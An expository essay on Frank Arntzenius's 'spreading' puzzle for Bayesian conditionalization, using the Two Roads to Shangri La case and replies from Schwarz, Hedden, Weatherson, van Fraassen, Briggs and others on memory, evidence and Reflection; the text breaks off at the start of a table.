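# Arntzenius on spreading credence as a problem for conditionalization

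## What is spreading, and which case shows it?

In Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree, spreading occurs when a person regains some confidence in a possibility she had already ruled out. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius described it in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection*, a 2003 paper in the *Journal of Philosophy* that works through five short puzzles. He held that a perfectly rational person can change her mind in this way. Conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for revising beliefs, does not allow such a change, so if he is right, a rational person need not always follow the rule. The simplest of the puzzles concerns a traveler on her way to Shangri La.

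### Credence and conditionalization

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. In *Understanding Conditionalization*, Meacham (2015) describes credence 0 as being virtually certain that a proposition is false and credence 1 as being virtually certain that it is true. The word "virtually" allows for cases like an endless series of fair coin tosses, where one should have credence 1 that at least one toss lands tails but should not be strictly certain of it.

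Conditionalization concerns what to do with credences when evidence comes in. On learning exactly E, a person's new credence in any proposition A should equal her old credence in A given E:

Cr_new(A) = Cr_old(A and E) / Cr_old(E), provided Cr_old(E) is above 0.

Suppose someone has lost her keys. She has credence 0.6 that they are in her coat, 0.3 that they are in her desk and 0.1 that they are in the car. She searches the coat and doesn't find them, so her credence in the coat drops to 0. Her credences in the desk and the car scale up to sum to 1, which gives the desk 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and the car 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The desk is still three times as likely as the car. In Meacham's intuitive picture of conditionalization, all the credence moves onto the evidence, and the possibilities that survive keep their ratios to one another.

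Once her credence in the coat is 0, conditionalizing on later evidence can't raise it. When she learns something new, F, her new credence in the coat is her old credence in "coat and F" divided by her old credence in F. The numerator can't be larger than her old credence in the coat, which is 0, so her new credence is 0 too. A credence of 1 likewise can't fall, because the negation's credence would have to rise from 0.

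Many philosophers find this too rigid, since the coat might have a hole in its lining and a scientist might misread a gauge. In those cases, somebody made a mistake about the evidence. Arntzenius's case is more interesting because the traveler never makes a mistake.

### Two roads to Shangri La

The guardians of Shangri La occasionally admit a mortal, but their law requires that once inside, she not know which path she took. A traveler and the guardians agree on a plan that satisfies this law. The guardians will toss a fair coin to choose her path. If it lands heads, she travels by the Mountains, sees them on the way, and keeps her memories of the journey. If it lands tails, she travels by the Sea, but just as she enters Shangri La, her memory of that journey is replaced with a false memory of a journey by the Mountains. She knows all of this before she sets out.

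Suppose that the coin in fact lands heads. Write Cr0 for her credences before the toss, Cr1 for her credences on the road and Cr2 for her credences after she arrives. Before the toss she knows only that the coin is fair, so Cr0(heads) = 1/2. On the road she is looking at the Mountains, which she would not be doing after tails, so Cr1(heads) = 1. And on arrival, according to Arntzenius, her credence goes back down: Cr2(heads) = 1/2. The reason is that "you would have had the memories that you have either way", which leaves the fairness of the coin as the only relevant thing she knows. (Not everybody accepts this last value; Schwarz (2008), in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, is an early dissent.)

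Credence in heads rises from 1/2 to 1 by ordinary conditionalization. It cannot fall back to 1/2 the same way, because tails has credence 0 on the road and 1/2 inside the gate, and conditionalization cannot raise a credence of 0.

Her credence in heads is the same in Cr0 and Cr2, which is consistent with conditionalization if we ignore the journey in between. She was sure from the start that she would arrive with memories of the Mountains, and conditionalizing on something she was already sure of changes nothing. If she had slept through the journey, there would be no puzzle. The problem arises only because, for a while, she knew more than she did before or after.

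### How an intact memory stops being informative

Arntzenius attributes the fall to experience duplication, which occurs when two different histories end in the same experiences and apparent memories, so that the person can no longer use these to tell which history occurred. On the road, the traveler sees the Mountains if the coin landed heads and the Sea if it landed tails. Once she reaches the gate, her experiences and apparent memories are the same either way. The coin in fact landed heads and she remembers the mountains, but she would have the same apparent memories if it had landed tails and she had come by the Sea.

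So the Mountain traveler loses information although nobody has touched her memory, because how much a memory reveals about the past depends partly on whether one would have had it even if the past had been different. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right when the room is at 20 degrees, but one learns nothing about the room by looking at it. If she reasons afresh from the fair coin, the probability of her present memories is 1 given heads and 1 given tails, so her credence in heads is (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/2.

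A traveler who went by the Mountains loses her certainty in heads merely because she could have had a counterfeit memory if she had gone by the Sea. This happens even if the replacement of memories succeeds only one time in ten, so that nine Sea travelers in ten arrive remembering the Sea. By the same reasoning, a person who arrives remembering the Mountains should then have credence 1/(1 + 0.1), about 0.91, in heads. Her fall from certainty is slight, but her credence in tails has still risen from 0 to about 0.09, which conditionalization rules out just as firmly as a rise to 1/2.

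Philosophers already knew that forgetting is a problem for Bayesian rules. In *Two Principles of Bayesian Epistemology* (1991), William Talbott imagined being certain, one evening, that he had eaten spaghetti for dinner. A year later he will have forgotten the meal, and his credence that he ate spaghetti on that date will be roughly the frequency with which he ate it at the time, say 0.1. His credence, too, falls from 1 without any contrary evidence. But a defender of conditionalization can easily reply that the rule describes an ideal reasoner, who doesn't forget. The Mountain traveler's loss of certainty can't be blamed on forgetting, because her memory of the journey is vivid, accurate and caused in the normal way by the journey itself.

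Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, prefers duplication cases to forgetting cases for a related reason. When someone keeps a belief but forgets its source, the belief itself may be evidence that they once had good grounds for it, so it is hard to say how much evidence they have lost.

### What "spread out" means

The word "spreading" suggests a distribution of credence becoming flatter, and in Shangri La it does. But flattening alone doesn't violate conditionalization. In the lost keys example, suppose she starts with credence 0.9 that the keys are in the coat and 0.05 each for the desk and the car. If she searches the coat and finds nothing, conditionalization lowers her credence in the coat to 0 and raises the other two to 0.5 each. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, rises from about 0.57 bits to 1 bit.

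The reverse change, from (0, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), makes the distribution more peaked, but conditionalization cannot produce it because the coat had credence 0. The kind of spreading that is a problem for conditionalization is therefore the return of credence to excluded possibilities, regardless of how evenly the credence is then distributed.

One might suspect that the trouble comes from describing the case too coarsely. Perhaps the traveler does learn something at the gate, and it is just that "heads" and "tails" are too crude to express it. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out in 1982 how far this kind of repair can go, and Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, restates and extends their result. Take old credences P and new credences P′ over the same possibilities. The change between them counts as conditionalization in a larger space if there is a richer set of possibilities,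 agreeing with P about the original ones, that contains some proposition E such that learning E yields P′. Diaconis and Zabell proved that such a space exists if and only if there is a number B, at least 1, with

P′(ω) ≤ B × P(ω) for every possibility ω.

In the larger space, the new credence in ω is the credence in "ω and E" divided by the credence in E. That can't exceed P(ω) divided by the credence in E, so the bound has to hold, and B can be 1 over the credence in E.

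When the bound does hold, the repair allows even changes in credence that a person can't explain. Suppose she moves from 1/2 to 3/4 in heads and can't say what prompted her. We can imagine a bell that always rings after heads and rings one time in three after tails. It rings with probability 2/3, so if she had heard it, her credence in heads should have become (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4, which matches the change she made.

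There is no such bell for the traveler, because the condition would require 1/2 ≤ B × 0, and no B satisfies that. Huttegger points out that when there are finitely many possibilities, the condition requires only that nothing with credence 0 becomes positive, and spreading violates this. He takes such a failure to indicate, at least to a first approximation, that no learning event supports the change and that the change is epistemically irrational. Arntzenius grants that the traveler acquires no evidence at the gate in any straightforward sense, but he denies that she is irrational. The theorem can't settle that disagreement, but it does rule out that she is conditionalizing on something her language can't express.

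Denying that she is ever quite certain on the road doesn't help much either. Let Cr1(tails) be 0.001, in case the Mountains are a mirage. A rise to 1/2 is then a 500-fold increase, so B must be at least 500, and a larger space exists. But in that space, the proposition she learns must have had a credence of at most 1 in 500, whereas she fully expected to walk through the gate remembering the Mountains, as she does. By the standard of conditionalization, the fall in her credence in heads still isn't a response to her evidence.

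The ratio formula gives no value when the evidence itself had credence 0. Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 theory of probability supplies conditional credences for many such cases, and these can raise other propositions above credence 0 as well. The theory doesn't help here, again because her experiences at the gate had a credence of about 1.

### Shifting, and the other four puzzles

"Spreading" is one of two terms, along with "shifting", that Arntzenius uses to diagnose what goes wrong in the five puzzles, and is not the name of any of them. Katja Grace lists the puzzles in *Person moments make sense of anthropics* as Two Roads to Shangri La, The Prisoner, John Collins's Prisoner, Sleeping Beauty and Duplication.

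Credence shifts when a person watches a clock. At noon she has credence 1 that it is now noon. A minute later she has credence 0 in that and credence 1 that it is now 12:01, which had credence 0 before. This also violates conditionalization, but much less seriously, because all her credence has only moved forward with time. Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, represents each possibility as a pair ⟨t, w⟩, where t is the current time and w is the entire course of the world. When z units of time pass, ⟨t, w⟩ becomes ⟨t + z, w⟩. Since w stays the same, shifting by itself can never alter a credence about how a coin landed. Spreading in Shangri La does alter such a credence, because it puts credence back on worlds that had fallen to 0.

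Arntzenius attributes the problem in the Prisoner case to shifting. A man sits in a cell without a clock, knowing that a coin toss has settled whether the guard will turn the light off at midnight or leave it on. By half past eleven, his imperfect sense of time has moved on. If he has credence 0.2 that midnight has already passed, seeing the light still on lowers his credence in the "off" outcome from 1/2 to 4/9. In John Collins's version, he has two clocks an hour apart and knows that one of them is right. His credences about the coin then change by ordinary conditionalization on what the clocks show while the light is on, but they violate Reflection, van Fraassen's principle that one's present credences should match the credences one expects to have later. Here too the problem arises because he doesn't know what time it is, and he doesn't regain credence in any outcome of the toss that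 he had ruled out.

Sleeping Beauty and Duplication belong with Shangri La because both involve experience duplication. Sleeping Beauty knows that researchers will wake her only on Monday if a coin lands heads, and on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. In the tails case, a drug erases her memory of the Monday waking before she wakes on Tuesday. She can't tell one waking from the other, so her credence about what day it is spreads over Monday and Tuesday. In Duplication, a perfect copy of a person comes into existence with her apparent memories, and her credence spreads over being the original and being the copy.

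In both of those cases the uncertainty is self-locating, meaning that it concerns what time it is or who one is rather than what the world is like. Arntzenius uses Shangri La to argue that spreading is also a problem for conditionalization when the beliefs concern plain facts. The traveler knows who and where she is, and she may carry a perfect watch. Her credence rises from 0 in the proposition that a particular coin landed tails, whose truth does not depend on who considers it or when. Spohn also separates Shangri La from self-location. He handles the Prisoner with his rules for temporal self-location, and Shangri La with his treatment of anticipated forgetting and other changes of belief that do not come from reasoning. "Forgetting" fits the Sea traveler better than the Mountain traveler, but the separation from self-location seems right.

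Some readers will think the Mountain traveler could reasonably go on believing what she knew on the road. In a footnote, Arntzenius falls back on the weaker claim that it is at least permissible for her credence to spread, even if nothing compels it. This is enough for his purpose, because conditionalization is supposed to be a requirement on every rational person, so one permissible departure from it is a counterexample. Even the weaker claim won't satisfy everyone, since Schwarz argues, from cases of duplication much like these, that people whose evidence deteriorates should hold on to their earlier beliefs.

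## Must the traveler's credence fall to one half?

Arntzenius defends the fall in a single sentence, but the reasoning has several steps, and different philosophers reject different ones. Written out, it goes like this:

1. In Shangri La, the traveler would have the same experiences and apparent memories whichever route she had taken.
2. So her present evidence is neutral between the routes.
3. What she should believe now depends only on the evidence she has now.
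4. The coin was fair, and with no other evidence about a toss, one's credence should match the known chance.
5. So Cr2(heads) = 1/2.

In the story, the traveler's experiences are the same whichever route she took. She can notice how confident she is, so her credences have to match too. Schwarz (2008), in *What if I went by the Sea?*, considers guardians who make the Sea traveler nearly certain that she came by the Mountains. If they did this only after she had entered, and if Arntzenius is right about the fall, the Mountain traveler could work out her route by noticing that her credence in heads was only 1/2 and inferring that nobody had implanted it. So the guardians have to act just before she reaches the gate.

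The traveler may set her credence by the coin's chance if her evidence is neutral about how the coin landed. A credence should match a known chance only when one has no better information about the outcome, and on the road she has better information because she can see the Mountains. She can return to the chance only if she no longer has that information or may no longer use it. It remains in dispute whether her evidence is neutral and whether her belief has to follow it.

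### Keeping a belief without present evidence

Schwarz, in *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, accepts that the traveler's evidence is neutral. He rejects the third step of the argument, the present-evidence view, in favor of the weaker view that what a person should believe depends on the evidence she has now or had earlier. The two views rarely conflict in ordinary life, because when someone forgets how she learned something, the fact that she still believes it is usually evidence that it's true. They conflict in Shangri La because the traveler doesn't trust that kind of evidence.

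To separate the views, Schwarz imagines choosing between two robots that pick up tennis balls and put them into green baskets. Each has sensors and a small register that records where the balls and baskets are and controls the robot's movements. The Conservative model keeps an entry until its sensors pick up evidence against it. The Cartesian model erases the register at every instant and refills it from its current sensor readings, so it loses track of the basket in the corner as soon as it turns toward a ball. The Conservative model will obviously do the job better. Schwarz concludes only that the Conservative model's way of handling information isn't irrational, which is enough to refute the present-evidence view.

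A reader of the post asked why the contents of the register aren't present evidence. If they are, the Conservative robot is also following its present evidence, and the example no longer separates the two views. But neither robot can inspect its register, and the register represents belief in the example because the robot acts on it. If a belief counted as evidence for itself, everybody would have some evidence for whatever they believed, and the advice to fit belief to evidence would lose most of its content. A better objection is that nobody tampers with the robots' registers. The Conservative robot does well because its old entries are usually right, whereas the traveler knows that on one of the two routes the guardians may have rewritten hers.

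Schwarz agrees that the traveler would be foolish to infer from her memories that she came by the Mountains. But he suggests that she needn't infer anything. She was already certain that she came that way and learned nothing new at the gate, so she may go on believing it.

In his 2025 paper, Schwarz makes the stronger claim that a person in this sort of position should keep her belief. His claim rests on the conservative view, which is roughly that learning E and nothing else should not change a person's credence in a proposition if the proposition can't change its truth value and her credence in it doesn't depend on whether she is about to learn E. When she is certain in advance that she will learn E, this reduces to what he calls "Expected News is No News". On the Mountain road the toss is over, Cr1(heads) = 1, and the traveler fully expects to arrive remembering the Mountains. So by this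 principle Cr2(heads) should also be 1.

In Schwarz's main example, a woman builds a perfect duplicate of her brain in a vat and switches it on on Friday. The two brains now have the same experiences and apparent memories. If internally identical subjects in the same world have the same evidence, and that evidence favors neither of them, then the present-evidence view implies that she should become 50 percent confident that she is the brain in the vat. Schwarz thinks this is wrong, because on Monday she was confident that she was an ordinary person, and she has since learned nothing that she would have regarded as a reason for doubt.

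Following the evidence would also make her beliefs less accurate, and she could see this coming. The same goes for the traveler. On the road she is certain of heads, so by her own lights a later credence of 1 will be exactly right and a later credence of 1/2 will be halfway to wrong. Schwarz, in *Shangri La Variations*, puts this as a question about planning. If a traveler on the Mountain road could choose how her credence will change at the gate, and wanted it to be as accurate as possible, she should plan to remain confident. (He also argues that people who follow deteriorating evidence will accept bets that are sure to lose money.)

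A further complaint concerns self-deception. Suppose a woman finds a lump in her neck that could be cancer or a harmless cyst. She has someone build 100 duplicates of her, all with harmless cysts. If she follows her present evidence, she will become about 99 percent confident that her own lump is harmless, although nothing she has done affects her health. This complaint has less force in Shangri La. Before the toss, the traveler knows that on either route she will end up with credence 1/2 in heads, which is the credence she already has, so she can't use the journey to move her opinion in a direction she likes. At most, she can lose unwelcome evidence that she gained on the road.

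A defender of the present-evidence view can answer that losing information naturally makes one's beliefs less accurate, which is a misfortune rather than a fault. Schwarz replies that the woman with the vat does not have to become unsure and could just keep her belief.

### Does rationality depend on the past?

Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, traces the appeal of Arntzenius's case to internalism, roughly the idea that what a person should believe depends only on what she has access to. In Shangri La, the traveler no longer knows how the coin landed or what her credences on the road were, and it seems unreasonable to hold her to information she doesn't have. But if conditionalization is a kind of coherence between credences at different times, her lack of access is irrelevant, because credences can cohere or fail to cohere whether or not anyone can check.

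Meacham adds that the case shows how to attack any norm that links credences across time. The critic describes a person who can't recover the relevant facts about her past, then objects that it is unreasonable to hold her to them. If this method works, it works against all such norms, so conditionalization has no special problem. Meacham doesn't say whether to give up the norms or the internalism, though he develops a version of conditionalization that refers only to the present.

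Hedden (2015), in *Time-Slice Rationality*, is willing to give up the norms. On his view, what a person should believe at a time never depends directly on her attitudes at other times, and she should treat her beliefs about her own past opinions just as she treats her beliefs about other people's opinions. He agrees with Arntzenius that the traveler's credence should be 1/2.

One of Hedden's reasons for rejecting norms across time is a mild internalism, the view that a person's perspective on the world consists in her present mental state. The other comes from puzzles about personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a woman's body in New York and creates two perfect duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. Hedden thinks we needn't settle this to work out what the duplicate in Los Angeles should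 believe, as long as we know what evidence she has. Schwarz agrees that the metaphysics of identity is irrelevant, but he doesn't think this rules out norms across time. Such norms can apply wherever one belief state develops out of another, whether or not the same person has both.

In *Don't Stop Believing*, Carr (2015) objects that a view like Hedden's excuses too much. She first describes a man with strong opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime. He learns of a study that counts against them, then involuntarily loses every belief about the study and carries on as before. Another person's beliefs change completely every minute, so she believes she is from Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph, though her beliefs at each instant fit together perfectly. If we judge these people one moment at a time, we find nothing wrong with either. Carr thinks they both obviously fall short of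 an epistemic ideal. She says the same of ordinary forgetting, even when the person can't help it, because people who can't help believing contradictions aren't ideally rational either.

These examples are persuasive, but they support only the claim that some norms reach across time. Carr doesn't use them to defend the traveler's certainty. She mentions Shangri La in a footnote, as a reason to look for a better rule than conditionalization that still links beliefs over time. She also notices a gap in the internalist argument. A person's past mental states are hers too, so rationality could depend only on her mental states and still depend on past ones. To exclude the past, the internalist has to add that only present mental states matter, which is so close to the present-evidence view that it won't persuade anyone who doubts that view. The remaining support is the intuition that the traveler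 can't reasonably be sure, which many philosophers find compelling.

### Is her evidence really neutral?

Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, accepts that belief should follow present evidence but gives a different account of that evidence. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, although he remembers neither the event nor learning about it. In his view, his evidence is the fact that they won, which he has retained since 2005, rather than his present impression of remembering it.

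Weatherson supports this with a variant of Shangri La in which the guardians offer each traveler a choice of two yeast spreads, Vegemite or Marmite. They toss the coin only for people who choose Marmite. If a Marmite eater goes by the Sea, the guardians replace her memories of the choice and the journey, and she arrives falsely remembering that she always preferred Vegemite. Sati prefers Vegemite and came by the Mountains. Joe chose Marmite and came by the Sea, and he now has the same apparent memories as Sati. Weatherson thinks that Sati knows how she got there, whereas Joe shouldn't be at all confident that he came by the Mountains. If so, they have different evidence even though their present experiences are the same. An internalist can reply that Joe is perfectly reasonable and merely unlucky, so the strength of the argument depends on one's intuition about Joe.

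If facts about the past can be evidence, perhaps the Mountain traveler still has conclusive evidence of heads. Suppose we hold simply that genuine memories are evidence and false ones aren't. The Mountain traveler genuinely remembers the Mountains, which rules out tails, so her credence stays at 1. The Sea traveler has no genuine memory of either journey. She has only the fair coin to go on, so her credence is 1/2. Before the toss, then, the expected value of her later credence in heads is

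1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4,

even though she knows that the coin is fair. Ordinary learning never has this effect, because under conditionalization a person's possible later credences, weighted by their probabilities, average out to her present one. This view also brings back the problem of self-deception. Suppose the woman with the lump starts out 50 percent confident that it is harmless. If she has the guardians send her by the Mountains just in case it is harmless, her confidence that it is harmless may rise to 1 and can't fall below 1/2.

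Schwarz devised a case called Three Chests as an objection to this kind of view. A treasure is in a red, a green or a blue chest, and you give each a credence of 1/3. On Monday the experimenter opens the red chest in front of you, and on Tuesday the green one. Whenever you see the treasure, he puts you overnight into the state you would have been in if the chest had been empty. So by Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests whatever happened. If the treasure is in the blue chest, both memories are genuine and your credence in blue should be close to 1. If it is in the red chest, only your memory of the empty green chest is genuine, which leaves blue and red at 1/2 each. Likewise, if it is in the green chest, blue and green are left at 1/2 each. Your credence in blue therefore goes up from 1/3 wherever the treasure is, and its expected value is about 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. This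 is worse than the result in Shangri La, where the Sea traveler at least returns to her original credence.

Weatherson's own view doesn't have this consequence. He holds that earlier knowledge remains evidence only if the person has no good reason to distrust her ability to preserve it. The guardians gave the Mountain traveler such a reason when they explained the plan, since the other result of the coin toss would have left her with a false memory. Sati has no such reason, because she remembers choosing Vegemite and only Marmite eaters were at risk. Weatherson also imagines a friend who watches the Mountain traveler's journey on a distant screen, through a camera hidden in the traveler's glasses. The guardians can't alter the friend's memory, and it seems the friend can be sure of the route that evening even if the traveler can't.

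So the Mountain traveler's memory gives her no usable evidence of heads, and both travelers have only the coin's chance of heads to go on. The expected credence is then 1/2, as it should be, and similar reasoning about the three chests would leave the credence in each at 1/3. As Weatherson acknowledges, it isn't clear why doubts about memory's reliability should remove the traveler's evidence, since he thinks memory only preserves evidence one already has. If memory were a source of evidence, such doubts would naturally weaken the evidence it provides.

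### What the guardians do on the Sea route

In Arntzenius's story, the guardians replace the Sea traveler's memory. This could mean several things, and whether anyone could keep her old belief depends on which is meant.

The guardians might implant only experiences, such as vivid images of the Mountains and a feeling of having always believed she came that way. The traveler's actual belief that she came by the Sea would survive. Schwarz thinks she should then keep that belief and disregard the images, which she knew she would have whichever route she took. A traveler who came by the Mountains can keep her belief too, and both will be right, so lowering their credence to 1/2 would discard information for no reason. Arntzenius probably had a more thorough change to memory in mind, though, because a traveler who could keep a true belief so easily would arguably still know her route, which the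 law of Shangri La forbids.

If the guardians implant the belief as well, keeping whatever one believes at the gate is no longer safe. Suppose the coin is biased nine to one toward tails and many people make the journey. Conservative travelers will all arrive certain that they came by the Mountains, and about nine in ten will be wrong. Schwarz grants that the Cartesian recovers better here, but he isn't very troubled, since one should expect a person to go wrong after irrationally acquiring a belief that contradicts all her evidence.

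The disagreement is sharpest in a variant that he credits to David Chalmers. The guardians toss a second coin on arrival and, if it lands tails, replace the traveler's memories and beliefs with those of the other route. If both coins are biased nine to one toward tails, the initial chance of going by the Sea and ending up with Mountain memories is 0.81, and the chance of going by the Mountains and ending up with Mountain memories is 0.01. The present-evidence view implies that a traveler who walked through the Mountains and still remembers them should have a credence of only 0.01/0.82, or about 0.012, that she did so. The conservative view implies that she should remain certain of it and conclude that the second coin landed heads.

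A conservative can still correct an implanted belief in some cases. If the guardians swap the memories whichever route the traveler takes, then anyone who arrives with Mountain memories must have come by the Sea. A traveler who still trusts the description of the setup should then change her mind. Schwarz also points out, in a note on Three Chests, that a person with suitable dispositions could work out from the degree of her implanted belief what she had seen before the tampering.

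The guardians can prevent this by putting the Sea traveler into exactly the state she would have been in if she had come by the Mountains. Whatever credence c in heads the Mountain traveler ends up with, the Sea traveler will then have it too. The Mountain traveler can keep her certainty, but only if she would have been just as certain, and wrong, after coming by the Sea. Before the toss, the expected squared error of her later credence is

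1/2 × (1 − c)² + 1/2 × c²,

which is 1/2 when c = 1 and reaches its minimum of 1/4 when c = 1/2.

Schwarz discusses this kind of erasure only for Three Chests, where he recommends a credence of 1/3 in each chest, as if one hadn't seen anything, because one's beliefs on Wednesday can't depend on what one saw. The same reasoning would give both travelers a credence of 1/2, so in this version even a defender of the conservative view has grounds to accept Arntzenius's number. The defender would accept it only as the best the traveler can do in her position, since he still thinks that an ideal reasoner would retain what she had learned. Once the traveler is on the Mountain road, she knows that the coin landed heads, so she can see that a credence of 1 would be more accurate than the 1/2 she will end up with.

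## Does foreseeing the fall show that the traveler is irrational?

On the Mountain road, the traveler is certain that the coin landed heads and that she will soon be only half confident of it. These opinions are hard to reconcile. It seems that she should already be less sure if she trusts her later judgment, and that she shouldn't be content to end up with that judgment if she doesn't trust it.

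Bas van Fraassen turned this kind of suspicion into a principle in 1984. Reflection requires that a person's present credence in A, on the supposition that her later credence in A will be r, should itself be r:

Cr_now(A | Cr_later(A) = r) = r.

Her present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

Before the toss, the traveler satisfies Reflection. She thinks Cr1(heads) is equally likely to be 1 or 0, which averages to 1/2, and she knows that Cr2(heads) will be 1/2. Both values match Cr0(heads), which is also 1/2. On the Mountain road, however, Cr1(heads | Cr2(heads) = 1/2) = 1, where Reflection requires 1/2. If she had gone by the Sea, the same conditional credence would have been 0, which also violates Reflection.

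To satisfy Reflection and still expect the fall, she would have to look at the Mountains and be only half confident that she was traveling past them, which nobody recommends. Defenders of Reflection therefore have to object to the credence she will have once she reaches Shangri La, and anyone who defends the traveler has to find something wrong with Reflection.

### A vague credence on arrival

Van Fraassen replied to Arntzenius that the traveler's credence in heads should become completely vague on arrival, rather than settle at 1/2. Monton (2002), in *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian*, explains how this would help, using van Fraassen's treatment of ordinary forgetting. Van Fraassen had a croissant for breakfast, and he knows that in a year he won't remember it. He says he will then have no definite opinion about whether he ate a croissant on that date, rather than a low credence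 that he did. We can represent his later opinion by a set of probability functions whose values for that proposition cover the whole interval [0, 1].

For vague opinions, van Fraassen uses a general form of Reflection, which requires a person's present opinion to lie in the range spanned by the opinions she may come to have. Any credence lies between 0 and 1, so someone who expects to become completely vague satisfies the principle automatically. In Shangri La, only complete vagueness would satisfy it. The Mountain traveler and the Sea traveler arrive in the same state, so the range must include both the Mountain traveler's credence of 1 on the road and the Sea traveler's credence of 0.

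Arntzenius answers by comparing two travelers. The first never looks out of the window, so she has a credence of 1/2 in heads throughout the journey, and nothing happens at the gate to change it. The second sees the Mountains and becomes certain of heads. In Shangri La, the only relevant thing either of them knows is that the coin was fair, so it would be very strange if one had a credence of 1/2 and the other had no definite opinion. If van Fraassen replied that their different pasts justify the difference, he would need to explain why having once known the answer should leave a person unable to use a chance that she still knows.

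Monton points out that complete vagueness is also very hard to get rid of. Suppose van Fraassen watches a reliable, dated video of the croissant breakfast. He should become confident that he ate the croissant. But on the standard method, he conditionalizes each probability function in the set separately. Functions that gave probability 0 or 1 to his having eaten it don't change that value, so his opinion still covers the whole interval from 0 to 1.

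The same would happen in Shangri La if a friend who had watched the journey by camera told the traveler that she came by the Mountains. If the friend is right 99 times in 100 whichever route she took, a traveler with a credence of 1/2 would move to 0.99, while a completely vague traveler would remain completely vague. Van Fraassen devised a different model of belief revision that can raise a probability of 0, but only when the evidence itself had a probability of 0, which the friend's report need not have had. The vagueness reply saves Reflection but makes the traveler unable to learn from good evidence.

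### When to defer to a later self

In many cases, a person clearly shouldn't defer to her later opinions. In one of David Christensen's examples, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take LSQ should expect to become that confident, but she shouldn't be that confident now. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) collects such examples, including Shangri La, and works out what has to be true for Reflection to hold.

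The resulting principle, Qualified Reflection, makes two demands on the person's expectations before it applies. For the traveler on the road, we can write Cr1 for the present credences and Cr2 for the later ones. She should then satisfy Cr1(A | Cr2(A) = r) = r, provided that for every B that might be her total new evidence,

(i) Cr1(Cr1(A | B) = Cr2(A | B)) = 1, and

(ii) Cr1(B | Cr2(B) = 1) = 1.

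Condition (i) means she is certain she will keep treating the evidence as she does now, as conditionalization requires. Condition (ii) means she is certain her new evidence will be true. When both hold, Reflection follows from the probability axioms and a few idealizing assumptions. She will end up with credence r in A only if she learns something conditional on which her current credence in A is already r. Her current credence in A, conditional on ending up at r, is an average of these conditional credences, so it is also r.

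Condition (i) fails in the Shangri La case. Let B be the proposition that the traveler arrives with apparent memories of the Mountains. On the road, she is certain of heads with or without B, so Cr1(heads | B) = 1. She also knows that Cr2(heads | B) will be 1/2. Condition (ii) holds, since she will arrive with those apparent memories. She expects to receive true evidence but not to conditionalize on it, so Qualified Reflection doesn't require her to lower her credence in heads on the road.

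Briggs also gives a formula, Distorted Reflection, for people who don't expect to conditionalize perfectly. It replaces r with r − D, where D is the amount by which the person expects her later credence to exceed what her evidence supports, judged by her present credences. For each possible combination of new evidence and a later credence of r, she subtracts her present credence in A given that combination from r. D is the average of these differences, weighted by how likely the combinations are.

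On the Mountain road, there is only one combination to consider, in which she arrives with Mountain memories and a credence of 1/2 in heads. Given that combination, her present credence in heads is 1. So D = 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, and

r − D = 1/2 − (−1/2) = 1,

which is the credence she has. The negative sign means that she expects to be too doubtful later. On the Sea road, D would be +1/2 and the formula would return 0. Before the toss, her credence in heads given the same combination is 1/2, so D is 0 and ordinary Reflection applies. If the guardians' replacement of memories worked only one time in ten, she would foresee a credence of about 0.91, D would be about −0.09, and she would come close to satisfying Reflection on the Mountain road as well.

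This arithmetic can't independently show that she ought to be certain, because her certainty was used to calculate D. Briggs says that Distorted Reflection is just a consequence of the probability calculus, useful in the way Bayes's theorem is. Qualified Reflection makes the more substantial assumption that a person can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update. Arntzenius rejects this for Shangri La. Briggs and Arntzenius can still agree that the traveler does nothing wrong on the road by expecting the fall, while disagreeing about the fall itself.

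### Memory across all the possible journeys

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, respond to Arntzenius by denying that either conditionalization or Reflection is mandatory for a rational agent. Their analysis uses two conditions from probability theory. The first is that the agent's information forms a filtration, which means that she never loses the ability to tell two possibilities apart. The second is that the later time is a stopping time, which means roughly that she can recognize it when it comes. They describe a failure of the second condition as a case in which "later" arrives and the agent's credence that this is the time in question is strictly between 0 and 1.

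John Collins's example of a prisoner shows why a stopping time matters. The prisoner has two clocks, A and B, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. B is an hour ahead of A, and a coin toss decides whether his light goes off at midnight. Suppose A is right and the time is 11:30. The clocks read 11:30 and 12:30 and the light is on, which leaves three equally likely possibilities: A is right and the coin landed either way, or B is right and the coin left the light on. His credence that B is right is therefore 1/3. If B were right, the clocks would read 10:30 and 11:30 when the true time was 11:30, and his credence in B would still be 1/2. So if someone told him at the start that his credence in B at 11:30 would be 1/3, he could work out that B was wrong. His credence in B should then be 0, but Reflection requires it to be 1/3.

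The traveler has no such difficulty, because she can recognize when she enters Shangri La. Her case violates the filtration condition, because she can tell heads from tails by looking around on the road but can't after she arrives.

In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2004), Halpern reaches a similar diagnosis in a different way. He models a situation as a set of complete possible histories. At each moment of each history, the agent is in a state that contains all the information she has access to. She has perfect recall if, whenever she is in the same state at two points, whether in the same history or different ones, she went through the same sequence of states to get there. The situation is synchronous if she always knows what time it is.

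Halpern proves that when a situation is synchronous and the agent has perfect recall, her credences about which history is actual change by conditionalization. A general form of Reflection follows, in which her present credence is an average of her possible later ones, weighted by how likely she is to get the evidence that leads to each. With perfect recall alone, her present credence is still some weighted average of the later ones, but the weights need not be the probabilities of getting that evidence.

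A watch would make Shangri La synchronous, but the traveler would still lack perfect recall. There are two possible histories:

| Coin | Before the toss | On the road | In Shangri La |
|---|---|---|---|
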